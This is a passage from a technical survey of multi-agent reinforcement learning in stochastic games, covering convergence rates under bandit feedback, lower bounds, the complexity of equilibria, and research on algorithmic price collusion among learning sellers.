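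The pull also shifts the target away from equilibrium by an amount of order ε, so ε has to fall over time. With ε set to t^(−1/8) in round t, the gap is also of order t^(−1/8) in every round, with high probability. The rate improves to t^(−1/6) if only the expected error needs to be bounded. Both rates are slow. After a million rounds, t^(−1/8) is still 0.18 and t^(−1/6) is 0.1.

In stochastic games where play reaches every state within a bounded expected time, whatever the players do, the rate is just slower than t^(−1/9). Without that condition, Cai and colleagues prove a weaker property that they call path convergence, at the rate t^(−1/10). At each visit to a state, they measure the gap in its stage game, assuming that both players will play an equilibrium from the next stage onwards, and they average these gaps over all visits. Suppose that state 2 in the running example were absorbing.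 After a few stages in state 1, play would stay in state 2, so the average would barely depend on the strategies in state 1. This is why the guarantee can hold even though the players soon stop collecting data about state 1.

### Why current strategies converge more slowly than averages

Fiegel, Menard and colleagues proved in *The Harder Path* (2025) that much of this slowness is unavoidable. Even in one-state games with two actions per player, no payoff-based rule can guarantee that the root-mean-square gap of its current strategies shrinks faster than T^(−1/4).

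Their proof uses the following game, where each cell gives the probability that player 1 loses the round. Player 1 knows everything about the game except the sign of the small number ε.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In equilibrium, Player 2 always mixes evenly. Player 1 should play top with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is 0.59 if ε = 0.05 and 0.43 if ε = −0.05, so Player 1 needs to learn the sign of ε.

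Suppose player 2 plays left with probability 1/2 + δ. Player 1 then loses with probability 1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε if it plays top and 1/2 − δ/3 if it plays bottom. When player 2 is at equilibrium, δ is zero, so both probabilities are exactly 1/2 and player 1's results contain no information about ε. When player 2 is near equilibrium, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so player 1's results barely distinguish its actions.

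If player 2 always plays left, playing top loses 61.7% of the time when ε = 0.05 and 71.7% when ε = −0.05. Player 1 can detect this difference of 0.1 after on the order of 100 tries. If player 2 plays left 55% of the time, the difference is 0.01, and player 1 needs on the order of 10,000 tries.

Player 1 generally needs about 1/(δε)² tries. When only the averages have to converge, player 2 can switch between always playing left and always playing right, which keeps δ large and gives the usual rate of T^(−1/2). When the current strategies have to converge, δ must shrink along with the gap. If δ is also of order ε, player 1 needs about 1/ε⁴ tries, which corresponds to a rate of T^(−1/4).

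A player who saw the opponent's actions would not have this problem. They could record losses against left and right separately, and the loss rate of top against left differs by 0.1 between the two versions of the game, however evenly player 2 mixes. Fiegel and colleagues point out that if both such players keep trying every action, they can estimate the whole payoff table and play its minimax strategies, with a gap of order t^(−1/2) after t rounds. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rounds for players who see each other's actions and 100 million for players who do not.

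The missing observations cause this difference, since the lower bound applies to every payoff-based rule. The extra information does not automatically make fictitious play faster, because its action frequencies can converge much more slowly than t^(−1/2) even with known payoffs.

The lower bound shows that no rule can keep the root-mean-square gap below t^(−1/4)/236 from some round onwards in all these games. Because the constant is small, this threshold is only 0.00013 at a million rounds, so the theorem is mainly about how the error scales.

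### Two measures of error

*The Harder Path* also gives a lower bound of T^(−1/3) for the expected gap, rather than the root-mean-square gap, which gives more weight to rare, large deviations from equilibrium.

Suppose the players are usually near equilibrium but explore in a small share h of rounds, when the gap is about 1. Exploration adds h to the expected gap but √h to the root-mean-square gap. To keep the gap near 0.1, they can explore in 10% of rounds if it is measured by its expected value, but in only 1% if it is measured by its root mean square. They need about 1/ε² exploration rounds to learn a difference of ε, which is 100 rounds when ε = 0.1. The total is then about 1,000 rounds for the expected gap and 10,000 for the root-mean-square gap. For general ε, the totals are about 1/ε³ and 1/ε⁴, which correspond to convergence rates of T^(−1/3) and T^(−1/4) over T rounds.

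The T^(−1/3) rate therefore does not contradict the T^(−1/4) rate. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes only the T^(−1/3) bound in its review of earlier work. This can make the best known methods look further from optimal than they are under the stricter measure.

### Methods that reach the lower bound

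Fiegel and colleagues showed that both rates are achievable, up to logarithmic factors, by separating exploration from normal play. Both players run a standard low-regret algorithm in exploration rounds and play the average of their strategies from those rounds the rest of the time. They explore in round t with probability t^(−1/3) to minimise the expected gap, or t^(−1/2) to minimise the root-mean-square gap. Over a million rounds, they explore about 15,000 times with the first probability and 2,000 times with the second.

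The players have to explore at the same time, because otherwise player 1 would not know which of its rewards to learn from. They can arrange this by sharing one random number at the start, but strangers or competitors would have no way to do this.

A second method in the paper uses mirror descent with an entropy term. It needs no shared random number, but the players must know the number of rounds T in advance. With a fixed regularisation strength τ, the strategies come within about 1/(τ√T) of a target that is off by about τ. These errors balance when τ = T^(−1/4). The guarantee is good only near the end of the run. In a run of a million rounds, it is uninformative for the first thousand. The players could restart with a larger T whenever they ran out of rounds, but a complete restart would discard the strategies they had reached. Fiegel and colleagues propose a gradual handover instead,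 but this again requires a shared random number.

Cai and colleagues' 2025 method works in every round without shared randomness or a known end date. Each player privately runs a learning algorithm and plays the running average of the strategies it produces, so the strategies actually played converge whenever the averages do. The algorithm needs each action's expected payoff against the latest strategy produced by the opponent's algorithm, but the opponent also plays an average. Payoffs in a one-state game are linear in the opponent's strategy, so a player who sees the expected payoff of every action can recover the needed payoffs by subtraction. If ū_t is the list of payoffs against the opponent's t-th average, the payoffs against the t-th strategy its algorithm produced are t ū_t − (t − 1) ū_(t−1).

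A player that sees only its own rewards has to estimate ū_t, and the subtraction multiplies the estimation error by about t. The player must therefore repeat the t-th average for on the order of t⁴ rounds, so reaching that average takes on the order of t⁵ rounds in total. The gap at the t-th average is about 1/t, so after T rounds the gap is on the order of T^(−1/5).

Maiti and colleagues adapted this approach to games where players choose points in convex sets. They reached a rate of T^(−1/4) with high probability, using batches of only about t³ rounds. Their players observe the exact payoff of the pair of points chosen, without the noise from drawing actions at random from mixed strategies, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

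*Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to achieve a convergence rate of t^(−1/4) in every round, with high probability and without any coordination. It replaces the entropy with a log barrier, −Σ_a log π(a), which rises sharply as the probability of any action approaches zero.

The log barrier limits the large updates that follow a rare action. Suppose a player takes an action with a probability of 0.001, suffers a loss of 1 and uses a step size of 0.01. It estimates the loss as 1/0.001 = 1,000. Under an entropy-based update, it multiplies the action's probability by exp(−10), or about 1/22,000, and may not try the action again for a very long time. Under the log barrier, it changes 1/π(a) from 1,000 to 1,010, so the probability falls by about 1%. Both calculations leave out the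 regularisation and the rescaling that makes the probabilities sum to one.

The log barrier also avoids the exponentially small probabilities that made the smoothing bias so slow to remove. Suppose two actions have payoffs of 1 and −1. At a strength of 0.1, the strategy that maximises payoff plus 0.1 × Σ_a log π(a) plays the worse action with probability 4.8%, while a softmax player at a temperature of 0.1 plays it with probability two in a billion.

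### Extension to stochastic games

The lower bound also applies to stochastic games, because a one-state game is a special case. In October 2026, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* proved an upper bound of t^(−1/4), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound holds with high probability in all rounds at once if the expected time to reach any state from any other is at most some number L, whatever the players do. The players do not need to know L.

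The algorithm, called ARTD, combines log-barrier updates with a new way of handling value estimates. In Cai and colleagues' 2023 method for stochastic games, the value estimates both average out noise and determine the stage games, which need to stay steady. Slower updates keep the stage games steadier but delay learning the values. ARTD uses a separate table for each purpose. The first is a fast moving average that tracks the value of current play, and the players use the second to calculate the stage payoffs. They change the second table only after play has passed through every state at least once, and then move each entry towards the moving average by a small, limited amount. If the two tables are far apart, the players also lower the regularisation strength τ more slowly.

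The gap is proportional to τ. When τ is small, each revision lowers τ by a fraction of order τ⁴, so reaching a given τ takes on the order of 1/τ⁴ revisions. The gap therefore shrinks as t^(−1/4).

Players in ARTD need to know more than those in decentralised Q-learning. Each must know how many actions the other has and that their payoffs are opposite, and both must start with the same value estimates. They then recover the same reward from their opposite payoffs, so their estimates remain identical and the stage games remain exactly zero-sum. This removes the mismatch that Chen and colleagues had to control. A player unaware of having an opponent could not set up the algorithm as written.

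With A and B actions for the two players, the gap is at most of order

(A + B) (L + 1)^(1/4) / ((1 − γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4))

In the running example, L is 4. With rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1, and constants and logarithms ignored, the bound falls to 0.1 after about 6.5 billion stages. That number grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁹, so raising the discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by about two million.

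The table shows which methods have guarantees for stochastic games, and its rates omit logarithmic factors. The rates in the third column hold only if play keeps reaching every state.

| Method | One-state games | Stochastic games | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed best response with extra exploration (Chen and colleagues) | t^(−1/8) | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Entropy term (Cai and colleagues, 2023) | t^(−1/8) | Just slower than t^(−1/9) | 256 times with one state, just over 512 with several |
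| Running averages (Cai and colleagues, 2025) | t^(−1/5) | Not extended | 32 times |
| Log barrier (Fiegel and colleagues; ARTD) | t^(−1/4) | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |

The running-average method does not extend directly to stochastic games because it relies on payoffs being linear in the opponent's strategy. In a stochastic game, the opponent's strategy also affects which states come next, so the payoff against an average of two policies is generally not the average of the two payoffs. Cai and colleagues left stochastic games to future work.

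## Games that are not zero-sum, 2021–2026

The convergence proof for decentralised Q-learning relies on two properties of the minimax value. Every stage game has exactly one minimax value, and that value never changes by more than the payoffs do. Outside zero-sum games, equilibrium payoffs have neither property. In the following one-shot game, both players receive the payoff in the chosen cell.

| | Left | Right |
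|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.99 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 |

Top and left form an equilibrium worth 1, and bottom and right form one worth 2. Suppose the players have settled on top and left, and the payoff for top and right rises from 0.99 to 1.01. Player 2 now does better with right whatever player 1 does, so the only remaining equilibrium is worth 2. A change of 0.02 in one payoff has changed the value by 1, whereas it could change a minimax value by at most 0.02. Stage payoffs in a stochastic game include value estimates, so a small error in one state's estimate can produce a much larger error in another's, which means value iteration is no longer a contraction.

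Games with identical interests have structure that can replace the contraction. Baudin and Laraki used it for fictitious play, with players who know the game and see all actions. In 2026, Donmez and colleagues proved that a learning rule converges for players who see only the state, their own actions and their own rewards. The same rule also works in two-player zero-sum games, so players don't need to know which of the two kinds of game they are in.

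### Three speeds of learning

In this rule, known as actor-dual-critic, each player stores local Q-values q, a strategy π and value estimates v. The strategy is the actor, and the Q-values and value estimates are the two critics. Suppose a player took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′. It makes three updates, each based on the estimates it held beforehand:

1. q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + λ [ r + γ v(s′) − q(s, a) ] / π(a | s)
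2. In every state, it moves π a fraction α of the way towards a near-best response. This plays the action with the highest Q-value, except that with probability e it picks an action uniformly at random.
3. In every state, it moves v a fraction β of the way towards Σ_a π(a | s) q(s, a).

At stage k the step sizes are λ = k^(−ρ_λ) for the Q-values, α = k^(−ρ_α) for the strategies and β = 1/k for the value estimates, with 1/2 < ρ_λ < ρ_α < 1. The Q-values therefore change fastest and the value estimates slowest. This gives the Q-values time to become accurate for the opponent's current strategy, and the strategies time to approach an equilibrium of the current stage games before those games change much.

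Decentralised Q-learning stores no strategy, and its guarantee applies to averages of past mixed strategies. The rule here has a guarantee for the strategies the players are currently using, and it doesn't use the separate inner loops of Chen and colleagues' method.

With probability 1, the most a player can gain by switching strategy is eventually at most

2eR / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest expected reward in absolute size. The bound comes from the player's own exploration, because its strategy is already a response to the other player's. Exploring costs at most 2eR in immediate reward per stage, plus at most 2eγR/(1 − γ) from moving to worse states. These add up to 2eR/(1 − γ), and summing over all discounted stages contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). In the running example the bound is 16e, or 0.032 at an exploration rate of 0.002. The corresponding bound for model-free fictitious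 play was 576e.

The theorem has a stronger condition on the states than decentralised Q-learning does, because every joint action in every state must have a positive chance of leading directly to every state. The running example satisfies this, but Littman's soccer game does not, since a player cannot cross the grid in one move. Donmez and colleagues leave weaker conditions to future work. They concentrate on identical interests and only outline the zero-sum proof, which closely follows the 2021 argument.

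### Why a shared payoff keeps rising

Suppose two players receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Player 1 shows heads 60% of the time and player 2 shows heads 40% of the time, so they match with probability 0.48. Player 1's best response is tails and player 2's is heads. If each player moves 1% of the way to their best response, either move alone would raise the probability of matching by 0.0012. Together the moves raise it by 0.00233 instead of 0.0024, because each player is responding to a strategy that the other is moving away from.

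As in Baudin and Laraki's argument, such losses have a finite sum, so the stage payoffs can fall occasionally, but by less and less. Donmez and colleagues call this quasi-monotonicity. Since the payoffs are also bounded, they converge. The players then face a fixed common-interest game in each state, and their strategies approach an equilibrium.

The argument depends on players moving towards a near-best response instead of a softmax. Suppose a player has Q-values of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and already shows heads 90% of the time. At a temperature of 1, softmax would show heads only 73% of the time, so moving towards softmax would lower the player's payoff.

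When actions are hidden, a player's Q-values lag behind the true payoffs, and the players' value estimates differ because each learns from its own noisy experience. To control these errors, the theorem for identical interests also requires the exponents to satisfy ρ_α ≥ 1.5ρ_λ and ρ_α + ρ_λ > 1.5. Donmez and colleagues state that the mismatch between the players' estimates shrinks like 1/k. But their equations remove only a fraction (1 − γ)/k of a uniform mismatch at stage k, so it shrinks like k^(−(1−γ)). The proof still seems to work if ρ_α > γ, which the theorem does not require.

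The simulations used random games with three states, three actions per player, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. The zero-sum game had two players and the identical-interest game had three. With an exploration rate of 0.002, the bound on the gain from switching is 0.1. Averaged over ten runs of ten million stages, the gain fell below this bound in both games. In the zero-sum game, performance was comparable to that of decentralised Q-learning.

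These runs do not test the ordering of the three speeds. The exponents were 0.6 for λ and 0.95 for α, but β was 10/k, so at the end of the runs the value estimates were still moving more than four times as fast as the strategies. β would not fall below α until about stage 10^20. The players evidently did well without the separation that the proof relies on.

### Choosing a better equilibrium with one bit

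In the climbing game, actor-dual-critic players may settle on the equilibrium worth 7 instead of the one worth 11. Players with identical rewards can avoid this without communicating, as Yongacoglu and colleagues showed in 2021. When rewards differ, a player cannot tell from its own rewards whether an equilibrium is good for the others. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, let each player broadcast one bit after each phase of exploration:

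1. Each player draws one of its deterministic policies at random and plays it for a whole phase, with a little exploration.
2. From its own rewards, it estimates its policy's value U and the value of a best response.
3. If its policy is within a chosen tolerance of a best response, it broadcasts 1 with probability ξ^(C−U). Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1, and C is at least as large as any possible U. Otherwise it broadcasts 0.
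4. If everyone has broadcast 1, it adds one to its count for that policy.

After enough phases, each player adopts the policy with the highest count. The players toss their coins independently, so their probabilities multiply and the exponents add. The players therefore all broadcast 1 at the same time most often at the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, although no player reveals a payoff.

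This example uses the climbing game with C = 11, ξ = 1/2 and a tolerance below 1, and ignores the small effect of exploration. At the equilibrium worth 11, both players always broadcast 1. At the equilibrium worth 7, each player broadcasts 1 with probability 1/16, so both broadcast 1 in only one phase out of 256 on average. In every other cell, at least one player has a better response and broadcasts 0.

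Kiremitci and colleagues measure regret as the total payoff lost relative to the best equilibrium. Its expected value after T stages is at most C₁ + C₂ log T + C₃eT, where e is the exploration rate. The last term remains because players choose policies from results that include exploration, which can change which equilibrium looks best.

The method searches only deterministic policies. It also requires the best equilibrium to be unique, because players who cannot see each other's actions might otherwise choose policies from different equilibria. The search can take a very long time. With ten states and three actions, each player has 59,049 policies, so two players have about 3.5 billion pairs to try. The guarantee assumes that players signal honestly, but a player who prefers a different equilibrium could keep broadcasting 0 until that one comes up.

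### Coarse correlated equilibrium

For games with no special structure, researchers usually aim for an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is weaker than a Nash equilibrium. A random device draws a policy for each player, and the draws may be correlated. Before the draw, each player either agrees to follow its drawn policy or commits to one of its own choosing. The device gives an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain more than ε on average by refusing while the others follow. A correlated equilibrium is a stronger requirement because players decide after seeing their own drawn policy. A Nash equilibrium is the case where the device draws independently for each player.

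In Shapley's variant of rock-paper-scissors, coordination can raise both players' payoffs. At the only Nash equilibrium, each player earns 1 on average. If a device instead draws one of the six pairs of different actions uniformly at random and both players follow it, each earns 1.5 on average. A player who commits to any one action instead of following the device faces each opposing action a third of the time and earns only 1 on average.

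In a game with one state, players reach a coarse correlated equilibrium if they each have low external regret. If each player's regret after T rounds is at most εT, picking a past round at random and playing the strategies used in it gives an ε-approximate equilibrium. Payoff-based methods can achieve this low regret without observing the opponent's actions.

### Where stochastic games become hard

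With several states, the result depends on the kind of policy the device may use. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, showed that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems, and most researchers expect none exists. This hardness result holds with two players, a fixed discount factor and a fixed error. It applies when the equilibrium condition must hold from every starting state. If the condition only has to hold for a given distribution of starting states, the proof needs a further conjecture.

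The hard games are turn-based, with only one player choosing in each state. This leaves nothing for a random device to coordinate within a state, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that the problem is still PPAD-hard when both players affect the rewards and only one controls the transitions, so the hardness does not come only from turn-taking.

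The problem becomes easy for a known game if the policy may also depend on the stage number. One can cut the game off after enough stages and work backwards from the last, finding a coarse correlated equilibrium of each stage game and using its payoffs as continuation values for the stage before. For unknown games, Daskalakis and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time method in which players learn separately but share random numbers.

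In V-learning, the players need shared random numbers only after learning, to pick a common point in their histories to replay. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the amount of data V-learning needs grows with the largest number of actions any one player has, not with the number of joint actions.

Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, asked whether players could do without shared randomness. The combination lock had already ruled out low external regret against an arbitrary opponent, but here all players use the same method. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm whose policies depend only on the state and step can give both players low regret in every two-player game, unless every PPAD problem can be solved in polynomial time. A similar result for three players covers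 policies that depend on the whole history. Both results hold even for a central planner who knows the game.

Foster and colleagues' proof turns a hard one-shot game into a longer stochastic game. Independent learners produce a list of policy pairs, one for each episode. A player who knew this list could watch the start of an episode, predict how the opponent would continue, and respond to it. If doing so never increases the player's reward, an approximate Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game can be recovered from the list. An efficient low-regret method would therefore solve the hard problem of finding that equilibrium. When the game is unknown, they show without any complexity assumption that the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of players.

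### A slower method without shared randomness

These hardness results apply to polynomial-time algorithms and do not exclude slightly slower ones. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives a radically uncoupled method that takes quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed discount factor, the number of episodes grows like (1/ε) to a power proportional to log(1/ε).

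The method splits the game into H stages and runs a separate learner for each state at each stage. These learners use mirror descent with optimistic steps, like those in Wei and colleagues' method. The main difficulty is that a change of strategy early in the game affects how often play reaches each later state. The learners at earlier stages therefore take smaller steps. Over T episodes, the step size at stage h is proportional to T^(−a), where

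a = (3(H − h) + 1) / (3H + 1).

With two stages and a million episodes, this is about 0.0004 for the first stage and 0.14 for the second. The error is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)), so halving it takes about five times as many episodes with two stages and about 1,300 times as many with ten.

Discounting limits the number of stages that matter. With costs between 0 and 1 and a target error of 0.1, the method needs six stages at a discount factor of 0.5 and 51 at a discount factor of 0.9. Even with six stages, two players and two actions each, the explicit bound is above 10^32 episodes, although it assumes that players see their exact local Q-values after every episode.

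A reward-only version estimates these values by keeping all strategies fixed for blocks of episodes. It requires that players be sufficiently likely to reach every state as long as they all keep exploring, and that they all change strategy at the same times. In four small test games, the possible gain from deviating fell over 1,000 blocks of 500 episodes, so the method can make progress long before the bound becomes informative.

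Yorulmaz and colleagues also show that if "ETH for PPAD" holds, a conjecture that a standard PPAD problem takes exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the kind of coarse correlated equilibrium that independent learners produce. This result applies to every fixed discount factor, provided the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. For a fixed error, their method needs only polynomially many episodes when players see their exact Q-values.

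Faster learning is possible if each player controls only its own part of the state. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) studies players whose rewards depend on everyone's states and actions, but whose next state depends only on their own state and action. Each player sees only its own state, action and reward. If play mixes well and keeps covering each player's states, each player's average regret against any fixed stationary policy falls like T^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors. This gives a coarse correlated equilibrium without shared randomness or coordinated updates. The result applies to long-run average rewards, not discounted ones.

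With separate transitions, players can sometimes reach even a Nash equilibrium without seeing the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves this for potential games in which players get noisy observations of their own states. Each player bases its strategy on a short window of recent observations and actions, which is enough because older information soon loses its value. The method takes quasi-polynomial time.

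### Sellers who see the price but not the rival's output

Competing sellers have partly opposed interests. Each can gain by selling more, but all earn more if they keep total output low and prices high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, tested whether Q-learning sellers could learn to keep prices high without seeing each other's output. They adapted a 1984 model by Green and Porter in which firms choose how much to produce, and the market price depends on total output and random demand.

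*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) describes a later implementation of this market. If the firms produced nothing, the price would be 290 or 310, with equal probability. Each firm sees only the resulting price. The state is the previous price, rounded to one of 37 levels.

Suppose two firms have no costs and each unit of output lowers the price by 1. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. If both cut output to 75, each earns 11,250, which is 12.5% more. But if one firm then secretly raises its output to 112.5 while the other stays at 75, it earns about 12,656.

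The rival cannot reliably detect such cheating. The price is 140 if both firms produce 75 and demand is low, but also if one firm produces 95 and demand is high. A firm that punishes every low price will sometimes punish an innocent rival, but if it never punishes, its rival has a reason to cheat.

Calvano and colleagues found that, given enough time, the algorithms learned to collude without instructions or communication, even though they could not see their rival's output. Both cheating and bad luck with demand could lower prices and start a price war, which was harshest at first and then gradually faded. The same team had found a similar pattern of punishment and gradual return to cooperation among price-setting algorithms in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020).

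Some later theory supports this result. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes work by Possnig (2023) on actor-critic learners in a repeated output game. The learners reach a collusive equilibrium with positive probability when their strategies depend on more than the last price.

Other researchers doubt that high prices require learned punishments. Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration. *Learning to Charge More* presents a model in which prices become fixed at a high level once experimentation ends. A seller revises its estimate for a price only when it charges that price, so it may never discover that a lower one would earn more.

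According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), Asker and colleagues found evidence that collusive behaviour comes from updating only the value of the action just taken. Their Q-learners had no memory of past prices, so they could not have punished earlier price cuts. A learner that uses fictitious play and knows the game would avoid this particular problem.

Collusion also depends on how much the algorithms explore and where they were trained. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites experiments in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a test in which collusion broke down when algorithms trained in one environment were moved to another market. The exploration experiments used price competition, so they do not directly contradict the result for hidden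 output. The price wars in the 2021 experiment are evidence that those algorithms had learned to respond to low prices, which poor exploration alone would not explain.
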